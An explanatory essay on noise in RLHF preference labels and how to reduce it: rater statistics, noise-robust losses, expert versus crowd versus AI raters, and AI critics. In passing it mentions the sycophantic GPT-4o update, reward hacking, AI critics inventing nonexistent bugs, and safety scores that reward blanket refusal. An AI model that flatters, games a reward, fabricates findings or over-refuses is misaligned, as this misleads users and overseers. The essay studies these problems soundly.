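For training, labelling new pairs is a better use of the budget than collecting more votes on the same pairs. Majority voting loses information because it discards whether the raters were unanimous or split. Training on all three votes for each of the 1,000 pairs would also give the equivalent of 480 clean labels, but they would cover fewer topics than new pairs would.

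This assumes that the pairs are free. If preparing a pair costs about as much as one rating, taking the majority of three ratings is as cost-effective as using single ratings, and it may be much more cost-effective if specialists write the prompts. Repeated ratings are also more valuable in a test set, where each label has to be right by itself. Neither more ratings per pair nor more pairs will help when a confident wrong answer fools every rater.

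### The Dawid-Skene method

Majority voting gives a careful rater and a careless one the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each rater's error rate from the ratings alone, with no gold labels. Here is a simplified version with five raters and ten pairs, in which A stands for whichever answer rater 1 chose:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
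|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Rater 2 | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Rater 3 | A | A | B | A | B | B | A | B | A | B |
| Rater 4 | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | A | B | B |
| Rater 5 | B | A | A | B | B | A | B | A | A | B |

1. Estimate the labels by majority vote. This gives A for pairs 1 to 9 and B for pair 10.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy by comparing their choices with those labels. Raters 1 and 2 match on nine pairs out of ten (90%), and the other three match on six (60%).
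3. Estimate the labels again, using these accuracies. If A is the better answer in pair 10, two 90% raters were right and three 60% raters were wrong, which has a probability of 0.9² × 0.4³ = 0.0518. If B is better, the probability is 0.1² × 0.6³ = 0.0022. A is therefore 24 times as likely as B, and its probability is 96%.
4. Repeat. Measured against the new labels, raters 1 and 2 are about 99% accurate and the others about 50%, no better than a coin. The probability of A in pair 10 rises above 99.9%, and further rounds change very little.

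The method has overturned a 3–2 vote because the three raters in the majority rarely agreed with other raters. The full version estimates each rater's error rate separately for each true label, so it can also detect a rater who marks nearly everything harmless.

The same table could also arise if Raters 1 and 2 are both pasting the pairs into the same chatbot, or both picking the longer answer. Dawid and Skene's method assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so it counts any unusual agreement as a sign of accuracy. It can therefore give these two raters more combined weight than three others who read the answers.

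Estimating raters' accuracy from their agreement also fails when most raters are wrong. The ratings fit equally well whether raters 1 and 2 are nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and the method settles on the first explanation only because it starts from the majority vote. With two raters, a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong, and with one rating per pair there is nothing to compare. A single accuracy figure can mislead when someone judges code well and medical advice badly. Ten pairs are too few for real use, since a developer with hundreds of raters will find some who agree closely by luck.

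### Twelve raters out of 200

A developer can instead test raters before the real work begins. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, looked for people on Mechanical Turk who could rate summaries. They admitted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Most still failed:

| Stage | Workers left |
|---|---|
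| Started the first test | 200 |
| Passed an attention check | 138 |
| Made at most one mistake in rating three summaries | 26 |
| Finished about an hour of further ratings | 12 |

The attention check was a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. The whole process cost $514, or $42.80 for each of the 12 successful workers. The cost was low partly because the first test paid the equivalent of $2 an hour.

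Zhang and colleagues then gave the 12 a new task, scoring how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another, and eight finished it. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but works for any number of raters. Alpha was 0.53 among these eight and 0.08 among 276 workers who had not taken the tests.

They also tried filtering the 276 workers' ratings after collecting them. Removing people who had worked too fast or done very few tasks barely changed agreement. MACE, a statistical filter that estimates competence from the ratings themselves, as the Dawid-Skene method does, worked better. A lenient cut-off kept 19% of workers and raised agreement (alpha) to 0.38. A strict cut-off raised alpha to 0.75 but left 12 of the 30 tasks with no ratings. Filtering afterwards cost $175 per usable worker, compared with $27 for testing people first.

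High agreement did not show that the ratings were right. When Zhang and colleagues compared a sample of 50 with experts' judgements, the screened workers' scores correlated at 0.03 with the experts'. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the workers' scores could be fairly good or actively misleading. The last stage of the screening had tested stamina, not accuracy, and one of the 12 workers who passed it had submitted most tasks in less time than it takes to read the article. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding a separate check of correctness.

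### Hidden test questions and repeats

Screening can't stop a good rater from becoming careless later. Many developers therefore mix "golden questions" into the work, which have known answers and look like ordinary questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that for preference data, these questions must both have near-certain answers and look ordinary.

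Golden questions need answers that are close to certain. Suppose a rater must get at least eight out of ten right. If attentive people give the expected answer 95% of the time, an attentive rater has a 99% chance of passing, while someone who clicks at random has about a 5% chance. If attentive people give the expected answer only 60% of the time, an attentive rater's chance of passing falls to 17%, so the test would reject most good raters because of ordinary differences in taste.

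In an experiment on Prolific, Liu and colleagues found that golden questions revealed raters' behaviour better than instructions to select a particular answer. One likely reason is that such an instruction is easy to spot while skimming. But golden questions detect only the mistakes their writer anticipated. A rater who always prefers the longer answer will pass if the right answers happen to be longer, so some questions should have a short right answer and a long wrong one.

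Showing raters the same item twice can test their consistency without an answer key. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The remaining judgments were not all reversals, because participants could also choose "about the same".

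In response, the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. They had already removed 151 of 972 judgements (16%) because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Dropping slight preferences makes a test more reliable, but dropping them from training data would also remove many of the near-ties from which a reward model could learn to give two answers similar scores. Removing inconsistent raters could make the remaining labels stricter, because the more consistent raters in PluriHarms were also stricter.

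### Which users pay attention?

A company can't slip golden questions into its users' conversations, and few users would answer the same question twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose another check for products that sometimes show two answers and ask which is better. The company generates one answer with a strong model and the other with a weaker one. Attentive users should choose the strong model's answer more often, while careless users will choose it about half the time:

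P(user picks the strong model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the strong model. If μ is 0.74 and each user makes 50 choices, a user with an attentiveness of 0.98 will pick the strong model about 37 times, and one with an attentiveness of 0.2 about 27 times. If μ is 0.98, the figures are 49 and 30, so the users are much easier to tell apart. If the models are equally good, both users will pick each model about 25 times, so the check can't distinguish between the users.

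Cai and Li estimate users' attentiveness with an alternating algorithm like Dawid and Skene's. It starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users, works out how attentive each user probably is, updates the guess and repeats. Cai and Li then keep the most attentive 80% of users and train a model on those users' choices with DPO.

| Prompts | Attentiveness of users | Win rate over the original model, all users | After filtering |
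|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Two distinct groups | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Spread out | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | Two distinct groups | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Spread out | 67% | 68% |

All the users were simulated. Their attentive choices came from a reward model and their careless ones were random, so they differed only in attention, as the formula assumes. Real users also differ in the questions they ask. Someone whose questions are so easy that both models answer them well will pick the strong model about half the time, however carefully they read. Cai and Li acknowledge that the ratings alone can't distinguish carelessness from easy questions, and suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account.

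If the "strong" model is also the more flattering one, users who enjoy flattery would look attentive and those who dislike it would look careless. In a case like the GPT-4o update, such a filter might have removed the people whose ratings could have warned OpenAI.

### Loss functions that expect errors

Developers can also leave the ratings as they are and change how the model learns from them. The simplest method is label smoothing, which treats each label as probably, but not certainly, right. If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, and L is the ordinary loss for a given label, the smoothed loss is (1 − e) × L(recorded label) + e × L(reversed label). This loss increases when the gap between the two answers' scores grows too large, so a single rating can't keep pushing them further apart.

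Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that smoothing leaves a bias. They change the plus sign to a minus and rescale:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × L(recorded label) − e × L(reversed label)] / (1 − 2e)

In the earlier dating example, the reward model gave the better answer a probability of 73%, so the ordinary loss was 0.31 with the right label and 1.31 with the wrong one. With e = 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. If 80% of labels are right, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss with clean data.

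The difference between the methods is clearest in the earlier example in which 90% of raters prefer A but 20% noise cuts its share of the labels to 74%. With unlimited data, each loss leads to a different result:

| Loss | Share of raters predicted to prefer A | Bradley-Terry gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74% | 1.05 |
| Label smoothing | 64% | 0.59 |
| Corrected | 90% | 2.20 |

Smoothing shrinks a gap that noise has already shrunk, while the corrected loss restores it. But the correction does not reduce the number of labels needed. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the trained model's error that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e). Since the bound is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, keeping it constant takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as noise-free data would, the same factor as before.

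The correction also requires the noise rate to be known and to be the same throughout the data. In practice, developers would try several values and keep the one that works best on held-out data. Suppose they choose 20%, but 95% of labels favour A on some easy questions. The corrected loss then has a target of (0.95 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 125% of raters preferring A, which is impossible, so training keeps widening the gap between the two answers' scores until something else stops it.

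Ray Chowdhury and colleagues report that their loss was more robust to noise than ordinary DPO and label smoothing on film reviews and Anthropic's HH dataset. They added the noise by flipping labels at random, which is the kind of error their loss is designed to correct. The choice between standard losses can also matter. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports simulations in which Bradley-Terry reward models did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but ordinary classifiers were more robust as errors increased.

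Label smoothing faces a harder test on real labelling errors than on artificial noise. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, trained two small Gemma models on 40,000 and 400,000 pairs without adding any noise. Label smoothing changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points on held-out pairs from the same dataset, and by between −3.4 and +2.4 points on RewardBench. These results show little sign of a dependable improvement, although the held-out labels presumably contain the same kinds of error as the training labels and so could hide some improvement.

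Duan and colleagues' own method did better. It builds each score from features that can only add to the score, and pushes most of their weights towards zero, which discourages the reward model from relying on incidental details. With one of the Gemma models and 40,000 pairs, held-out accuracy rose from 68.8% to 74.2%. On a test where the worse answers were deliberately made longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12, although nobody had specified length as a bias to correct. This suggests that the method can reduce some shared biases, which correcting for random flips cannot do.

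### Dropping suspicious labels or correcting them

SelectiveRM (May 2026) starts from the idea that similar answers should get similar labels. Pan and colleagues, who made the Cleanlab estimates for HH and other datasets, designed it to leave out labels that break this rule. It first turns every prompt and answer into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. It then matches the recorded labels with the reward model's current predictions in the way that gives the lowest total penalty. A match gets a high penalty if the two texts are far apart or if the label and the prediction differ.

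A label that contradicts the predictions for all similar texts has no good match. SelectiveRM can leave a fixed share of the data unmatched, which it sets using Cleanlab's noise estimate. If the estimate is 20%, it drops the worst-matched fifth, updates the reward model on the rest and repeats. Because it compares texts as well as labels, it can drop a suspicious label even if the two answers differ greatly in quality.

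Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets after flipping 20% of the training labels. They measured R², the share of the variation in the test labels that a reward model explains. R² rose from 0.09 to 0.31 on HelpSteer, from 0.40 to 0.46 on UltraFeedback and from 0.64 to 0.77 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Older methods achieved most of this gain, with the best reaching 0.28, 0.46 and 0.75.

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) keeps every label but requires some clean ones, so it sets aside 5% of the data as trusted labels. For every other item, a small network estimates two noise rates: the chance that raters would mark the answer bad if it were good (m), and the chance that they would mark it good if it were bad (n). Training adjusts these estimates until the corrected labels resemble the trusted labels on similar items. The reward model then learns with a corrected loss like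 the one for DPO, but with separate noise rates for each item.

To test it, they made some labels likelier to be flipped than others, depending on the predictions of another reward model. The table gives R² for each method:

| Method | Uses clean labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
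| TrainRef, the best earlier method | Yes | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM with one noise rate for all items | Yes | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

(A negative R² means that predicting the average label every time would have been more accurate.)

The fourth row shows how much worse a correction performs when it assumes a single noise rate. CleanRM leads on R², but on every dataset at least one other method had a lower average absolute error, a measure that penalizes large mistakes less heavily. CleanRM needs few trusted labels. On UltraFeedback with 20% noise, it still reached an R² above 0.47 using a fifth of the clean set.

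Both papers also used the reward models to train language models and had an AI rater judge their answers to harmful requests. With SelectiveRM, the share of safe answers from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 72.7% to 74.5% on HarmBench, a test made of jailbreaks, and from 21.7% to 26.8% on a set of prompts that invite toxic replies. With CleanRM, the share from the newer Qwen3-8B rose from 66.5% to 79.4% on HarmBench and from 28.7% to 51.5% on the toxicity prompts. These are useful gains, but refusals count as safe, so a model that refused every request would score 100%.

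The main weakness of both experiments is that they treat the datasets' original labels as true. For UltraFeedback, those labels came from GPT-4. The results therefore show how well each method undoes errors the researchers added, but not whether a corrected reward model judges answers better than the original raters did. Any mistake those raters shared counts as correct in the test.

### When the odd label out is right

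Suppose that a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what to take for a headache. Answer A cheerfully recommends ibuprofen. Answer B is duller and recommends asking a pharmacist first. Four raters pick A. The fifth used to work in a pharmacy, knows that ibuprofen and warfarin together can cause dangerous bleeding, and picks B. The fate of that label depends on the method:

| Method | What happens to the fifth rater's label |
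|---|---|
| Majority vote | The other four override it, and the consensus label looks the same as after a unanimous vote |
| Dawid-Skene | It counts as a mistake and lowers the rater's weight on every other pair |
| Attention checks and repeat items | It survives, because the rater reads carefully and would pick B again |
| Golden questions | It survives, unless the answer key contains the same mistake |
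| Filtering users by attentiveness | It survives only if the user usually prefers the strong model |
| Label smoothing | It stays, with the same reduced influence as every other label |
| Corrected DPO loss | It stays in the data, but the correction can cancel it |
| SelectiveRM | The method probably drops it if most labels on similar questions favour ibuprofen |
| CleanRM | It depends on who supplied the clean labels |

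The Dawid-Skene method can give the best rater the least influence. If the former pharmacy worker is right on all of 100 pairs, while the other four raters always agree with one another and are wrong together on ten, the method will estimate that the four are almost perfect and that the expert is right 90% of the time.

If 80% of labels on such questions favour ibuprofen and the assumed noise rate is 20%, the corrected loss aims for a preference for ibuprofen of (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 100%, treating every vote for B as a labelling error. Ordinary training would have kept a smaller gap between the two answers.

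SelectiveRM cannot distinguish a careless label from a well-informed one if both contradict their neighbours. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes clean labels are more consistent than noisy ones, and that errors that follow a pattern may break this assumption. For example, if most raters miss the same drug interaction, their wrong labels will be more consistent than the correct ones.

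CleanRM can do better because the trusted labels add information the other raters lack. If pharmacists supply them, the method can learn that the other raters' labels are unreliable on questions about drug combinations. But the correction works only if the two noise rates for an item add up to less than 1. Suppose raters approve a cheerful answer about medicines 80% of the time whether it is safe or not. Their ratings then contain no information about safety. In this case m is 0.2 and n is 0.8, so the sum is exactly 1 and the formula divides by zero. If they approve safe answers 85% of the time and unsafe ones 75%, the sum is 0.9, and the correction works but multiplies the remaining noise roughly tenfold.

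Using trusted labels also means choosing one answer to questions that have no right answer. In their CleanRM paper, Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with two replies, one offering practical help and the other empathy and reassurance. They describe both as appropriate but stipulate that the "true preference" is for practical help, so a label preferring reassurance counts as noise. For someone who wanted comfort, the correction would replace their preference with that of whoever wrote the clean labels.

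## Do expert review and AI assistance give better feedback?

No voting rule or corrected loss can supply knowledge that the raters lack. To get ratings of answers about whether two drugs are safe together, a developer can pay people who know about drugs, give ordinary raters AI tools to check the answers, or have a language model do the rating.

### Trained staff, public raters and GPT-4

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared two groups of raters on 209 pairs of answers written by a model from the Chinese company Baichuan. The prompts covered general knowledge, logic, tables, mathematics and other subjects. One group were highly educated employees trained in rating over several rounds, and the other came from the general public. Raters in both groups could prefer either answer or call the two equally good.

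The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and preferred opposite answers on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group had a preference and the other saw no difference. Yan and colleagues call the employees experts but don't report checking either group against known answers, so the agreement rate doesn't show which group was right when they differed.

They also tested an AI rater based mainly on GPT-4, which matched the employees 64% of the time. This figure and the 70% come from different pairs, although the main text of the paper compares them as if GPT-4 were the poorer substitute. GPT-4 rated only 85 examples, which the company's product team had picked mainly because the employees and the public disagreed on them. On these, GPT-4 agreed with the trained employees more often than with the public raters, whom it matched 44% of the time.

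Yan and colleagues also report that the employees differed from both GPT-4 and the public raters in 9% of cases. Together, the percentages imply that employees and public raters agreed on at least 62% of the 85 examples, which is odd for a set described as chosen for disagreement. Whether or not that description is right, the test gives no reason to think GPT-4 was a worse stand-in for trained staff than the public raters were.

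### Who labels restaurant reviews best?

Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, went further and trained models on each group's labels for 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier task, raters marked what each sentence was about (food, service, ambience, price or the restaurant in general) and whether the opinion was positive, negative or neutral. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that named what the opinion was about.

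Three crowdworkers or three students labelled each sentence, and a majority vote decided the labels. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, labelled each sentence five times, also with a majority vote. The expert, a doctoral student, revised existing labels. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are lowered by both missing and extra labels. The last two columns are for a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B trained on each set of labels and tested on 924 sentences that two experts had labelled.

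| Source of labels | Agreement within the group, easier task | Agreement, harder task | Trained model's score, easier task | Trained model's score, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 79.0 | 32.4 | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 63.4 | 50.5 | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 97.2 | 90.2 | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | – | – | 86.4 | 71.5 |

On the easier task, who labelled the data made little difference. On the harder one, training on the expert's labels gave a score six points higher than training on the crowdworkers'. Gemma's labels were far more consistent across five runs than the students' labels were with one another, yet they produced a worse model here. With another training method, Gemma's labels produced the better model. Five runs of one model aren't independent opinions, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

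The students' agreement on the easier task was low because two of them misread the instructions and marked every topic that a sentence did not mention as "neutral". Agreement in two batches fell to about half, and Donhauser and colleagues added a warning to the crowdworkers' screen.

The six points can't be carried over to preference data, because whether a diner liked the soup is a much clearer question than which of two essays is better. The expert had also helped curate the original dataset, and may have shared the test labellers' habits about which words to mark. With preference data too, expertise probably matters more when the task is harder.

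### What specialists cost and what they find

Labels from three crowdworkers cost about £0.41 per sentence. Donhauser and colleagues estimate that labelling a sentence costs at most 0.25 US cents with a language model run on one's own hardware, and about 36 cents with a commercial model such as GPT-5.2 Pro. Only the cheapest AI labels are therefore far cheaper than the crowd's.

Specialist raters cost much more. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) offered $250 an hour to people who could judge answers to questions about images, including college-level questions in 30 subjects. Three people judged each item. If each took ten minutes, one item would cost $125. At the $15 median hourly wage in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, the same 30 minutes would cost $7.50.

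For that money, the specialists found faulty answers that a program comparing final results would have rewarded. In the college-level and mathematics questions, they saw only answers with the right result, and they rejected 40% of them because the reasoning was flawed.

Even at this price, agreement depended on the instructions. In 61% of cases in the pilot rounds, all three raters agreed on whether an answer was correct. Some had objected to trivial or unanswerable points, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the picture didn't show which. After Yasunaga and colleagues told raters to look only for major errors and omissions, all three agreed in 75% of cases. If the raters' mistakes were independent, this would correspond to a rise in each rater's accuracy from 85% to 91%, although some of the gain must come from asking a narrower question.

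If rating errors are random, a $15-an-hour rater who is right 70% of the time is a better buy than a $250-an-hour specialist who is right 91% of the time. By the earlier formula, the specialist's label carries 67% as much information as an error-free one and the cheap rater's carries 16%, so one specialist label is worth about four cheap ones. But it costs 17 times as much, if both take equally long. The case for specialists rests on errors that cheap raters share, because adding more raters doesn't correct those. If none of the cheap raters can follow a flawed proof, for example, a thousand of them will approve it.

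### How Skywork divided the work between people and models

A developer can also buy a small number of careful labels and use AI to extend them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, did this on a very large scale. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million. The first stage had four steps:

1. People label a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. They must use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. They may consult AI assistants, but have to make the final judgement themselves.
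2. The researchers train a reward model on pairs that language models have labelled, and test it on the pairs that people have labelled.
3. For each human-labelled pair, they look for unchecked pairs that resemble it. They take up to eight if the reward model got the original wrong, and fewer the more confidently it was right. If it gave the right answer a probability of 60%, they take up to four; at 90%, one.
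4. Several language models label these new pairs and combine their verdicts. Each prompt includes similar pairs that people have already labelled, as examples to follow.

Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The second stage used no human labour. The language models judged a pair again only when its existing label differed from the reward model's preference. A further filter used a second reward model, trained only on the pairs that people had checked. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without any new labelling.

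Liu and colleagues tested this curation on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. They started from a reward model trained on a small, good "seed" set. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not raise its average score. Adding curated pairs kept raising the score, and 290,000 of them were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. The finished 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

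If the uncurated labels had contained only random errors, 12 million of them should have helped. They didn't, which suggests that the errors were systematic or that the pairs repeated what the model had already learned from the seed set. When Liu and colleagues reversed the labels of the pairs they had discarded and added those pairs to the training data, the average rose to 88.6. This supports the first explanation, because many of the discarded labels must have been backwards for the reversal to help.

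The curated data also made reward models' choices depend less on style. In the hardest part of a test for this weakness, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the better answer 86.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

### How much of the gain came from people?

Two smaller experiments were run in the first of the eight rounds. One compared ways of choosing which new pairs to add to the seed set. The average score rose by 0.1 points when language models did the choosing alone, which could easily be chance, and by 2.3 points when people did it. The other found that showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs raised the score by 0.9 points compared with leaving them unguided.

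The other experiment varied what the people had to work with:

| What the raters had | Average score | Gain over the seed model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the type of task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and the full protocol | 74.2 | +3.2 |

In the first row, people read two answers and picked one, as an ordinary rater does. They helped about as little as unaided language models did. Models trained on the three sets of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so a gain of 0.4 may not reflect a real improvement.

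So the credit belongs to people with tools, but the results don't show how much came from the people and how much from the tools. Finding out would require a test in which a language model had the same search engine and means of running code, with no person involved, and Liu and colleagues don't report one. They also suggest that their AI judges may have been too weak, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger. The largest gains came in the automatic second stage, where people contributed only indirectly, through the examples in the prompts and the reward models trained with their help.

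Other contractors have lost work for secretly using AI, but the Skywork raters used it openly and were required to use it for code. The difference matters for the data because a rater who looks up a fact and then decides adds something to the chatbot's opinion, unlike one who just pastes in its verdict.

### AI critics

An AI critic is a language model that points out possible faults in an answer, but the rater still decides how good the answer is. OpenAI's CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), reads a question and an answer, usually code, and comments on the parts of the answer that may be wrong.

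To train and test it, OpenAI needed code with known bugs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, then ranked different critiques of the altered code. They also noted whether each critique was thorough, whether it reported bugs that did not exist, and whether it complained about trivial problems. OpenAI recorded these separately because a critique can be good in one way and bad in another. For example, one that finds a serious bug but also makes a false claim may be more useful than one that makes two accurate but trivial complaints.

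The AI critics found more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but they also reported some that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

How much invention is tolerable depends on who reads the critique. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 programs contain a bug. A cautious critic finds half of the bugs and reports an imaginary one in 5% of the sound programs. A thorough critic finds 80%, but reports an imaginary bug in 30% of the sound programs. Assume that the rater finds no bugs unaided and accepts every report of a real one:

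| | Cautious critic | Thorough critic |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs missed | 100 | 40 |
| Sound programs with an imaginary bug | 40 | 240 |
| Wrong verdicts if the rater believes every report | 140 | 280 |
| Wrong verdicts if the rater sees through 90% of imaginary bugs | 104 | 64 |

The thorough critic is better only for a rater who can dismiss more than 70% of the imaginary bugs it reports. An experienced programmer can probably do that by running the code. A hurried rater with no training might do better with the cautious critic or without a critic.

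The Skywork project later gave raters a milder kind of help, AI-written notes on what to look for. The notes contained no findings, so they could not include an invented bug. Their benefit was correspondingly small, 0.7 points more than raters achieved without them, which is barely more than the difference between the sets of pairs.

Critics also make raters less independent, because a hundred people who read comments from the same critic may all overlook whatever it overlooks.

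### When may an AI rater replace people?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, object that researchers often report how well an AI rater agrees with people without saying how much agreement is enough. In their test, which sets a threshold, at least three people and the AI rater label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher then leaves out one person at a time and checks whether that person's labels or the AI rater's are closer to those of the remaining people.

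Suppose the AI rater does at least as well as Anna on 85 of 100 items, and Anna does at least as well as the AI rater on 90, with ties counting for both. Anna is slightly better but costs more, so the test subtracts ten points from her score. The AI rater's 85 must then exceed 80 by more than chance would explain. The AI rater passes if it beats at least half of the human raters in this way.

At least one language model passed on nine of ten datasets, but Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting, and one success was enough. A single model and prompt chosen beforehand would probably have passed less often.

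Preference datasets seldom meet the test's requirements because different people usually rate different pairs. *AltRA-Test* (2026) works with such datasets. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI rater's label, and checks whether the mixed group agrees as well as the all-human group. About 100 items are often enough. Language models passed in roughly half of the real cases, and the result depended mainly on the task.

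Both tests use human labels as the standard. An AI rater that shares the crowd's preference for a confident tone will therefore pass, and one that correctly gives low ratings to confident but wrong answers may fail. The tests are a good way to check whether a developer would get the same data for less money, but they can show that the data is correct only if the human labels are correct.

AI raters also share faults of their own. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, one task asked models to choose between a guess about whether a person in a photograph was rich or poor and an answer saying that the photograph doesn't show this. Llama 3.2 11B preferred the second answer only 21% of the time, which is so far below the 50% expected by chance that it is a systematic error. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger model of the same period, preferred it 94.5% of the time. The best models in that test were right on 72%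 of all items. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would surely do better.

Combining different models helps only if they have different faults. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gave models 80 choices between two possible next steps for a research project, one recommended by the project's authors and the other taken from a similar paper. When models disagreed with the authors, they sometimes did so in the same direction. The authors' choice wasn't necessarily better, so this is evidence of shared taste rather than shared mistakes, but it still means that a panel of several models is less diverse than one would expect from its size.

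### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are hard to rate because nobody can look up which of two would turn out better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) built a test from the opinions of experienced AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

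At first, one researcher's preference predicted that of a colleague in the other pair only 53% of the time. After the discussions, the figure was 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. Some earlier disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

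The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs. Random guessing on that many pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even this result is barely distinguishable from chance. Most other models scored closer to 50%. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models do worse when both proposals address the same question because they give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

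In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers could discuss their judgements with each other and the models could not. Someone from the project replied that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion, and added that when researchers had medium or weak confidence, they agreed only about as often as chance, even after talking. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal. The 77% therefore describes quick judgements on the clearest cases and doesn't show how well experts could do with a week.

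Being generally capable doesn't seem to make a model agree with these researchers. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general agentic tests, in which a model carries out tasks by itself.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found a smaller gap on scientific proposals in general. One AI judge ranked 80.5% of pairs in the same order as a human panel, compared with 83.1% for individual reviewers. But it picked the panel's favourite proposal for only 55% of the 20 research questions, while the reviewers did so for 70%. Picking the favourite is the ability that matters for best-of-n sampling, which keeps only the top answer.

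A low score on *TASTE* may mean only that a model's judgement differs from the researchers', and no result yet shows which judgement is right.

### Don't serious developers already pay for good feedback?

Someone who works on RLHF might reply that this criticism misrepresents how developers collect ratings, and that studies of bored crowdworkers are weak evidence about the models people use. OpenAI screened and trained its InstructGPT contractors, lawyers now earn hundreds of dollars an hour for rating, and Skywork's raters had to look things up.

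Expert review and AI assistance can give better feedback, but such feedback is scarce. In the Skywork project, people checked only some of the first million pairs, and models and filters handled the other 25 million. The survey of data workers found short time targets and little training at several large vendors. No vendor screens the users who press a thumbs-up button. Developers also have to act on good feedback when they get it. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update even though some expert testers thought it felt off.

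Expertise also doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), graduate students who had reviewed for conferences compared a trained model's research proposals with ones derived from published papers. The three students who judged each pair were unanimous only 5% to 12% of the time. If they could call a tie, as the results suggest, random choices would have been unanimous 11% of the time. Unanimity rose to between 27% and 32% when the rival proposals came from a model without the special training. The students could tell good proposals from mediocre ones fairly well, but they couldn't reliably choose between two good proposals, which developers need reviewers to do once a model has improved.

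When every expert misses an error, there is no disagreement to warn of it. Such errors become more likely as models take on work that experts cannot fully check. OpenAI's method of planting bugs is one of the few ways to measure how many errors reviewers miss, but it works only for the kinds of errors that somebody thought to plant.
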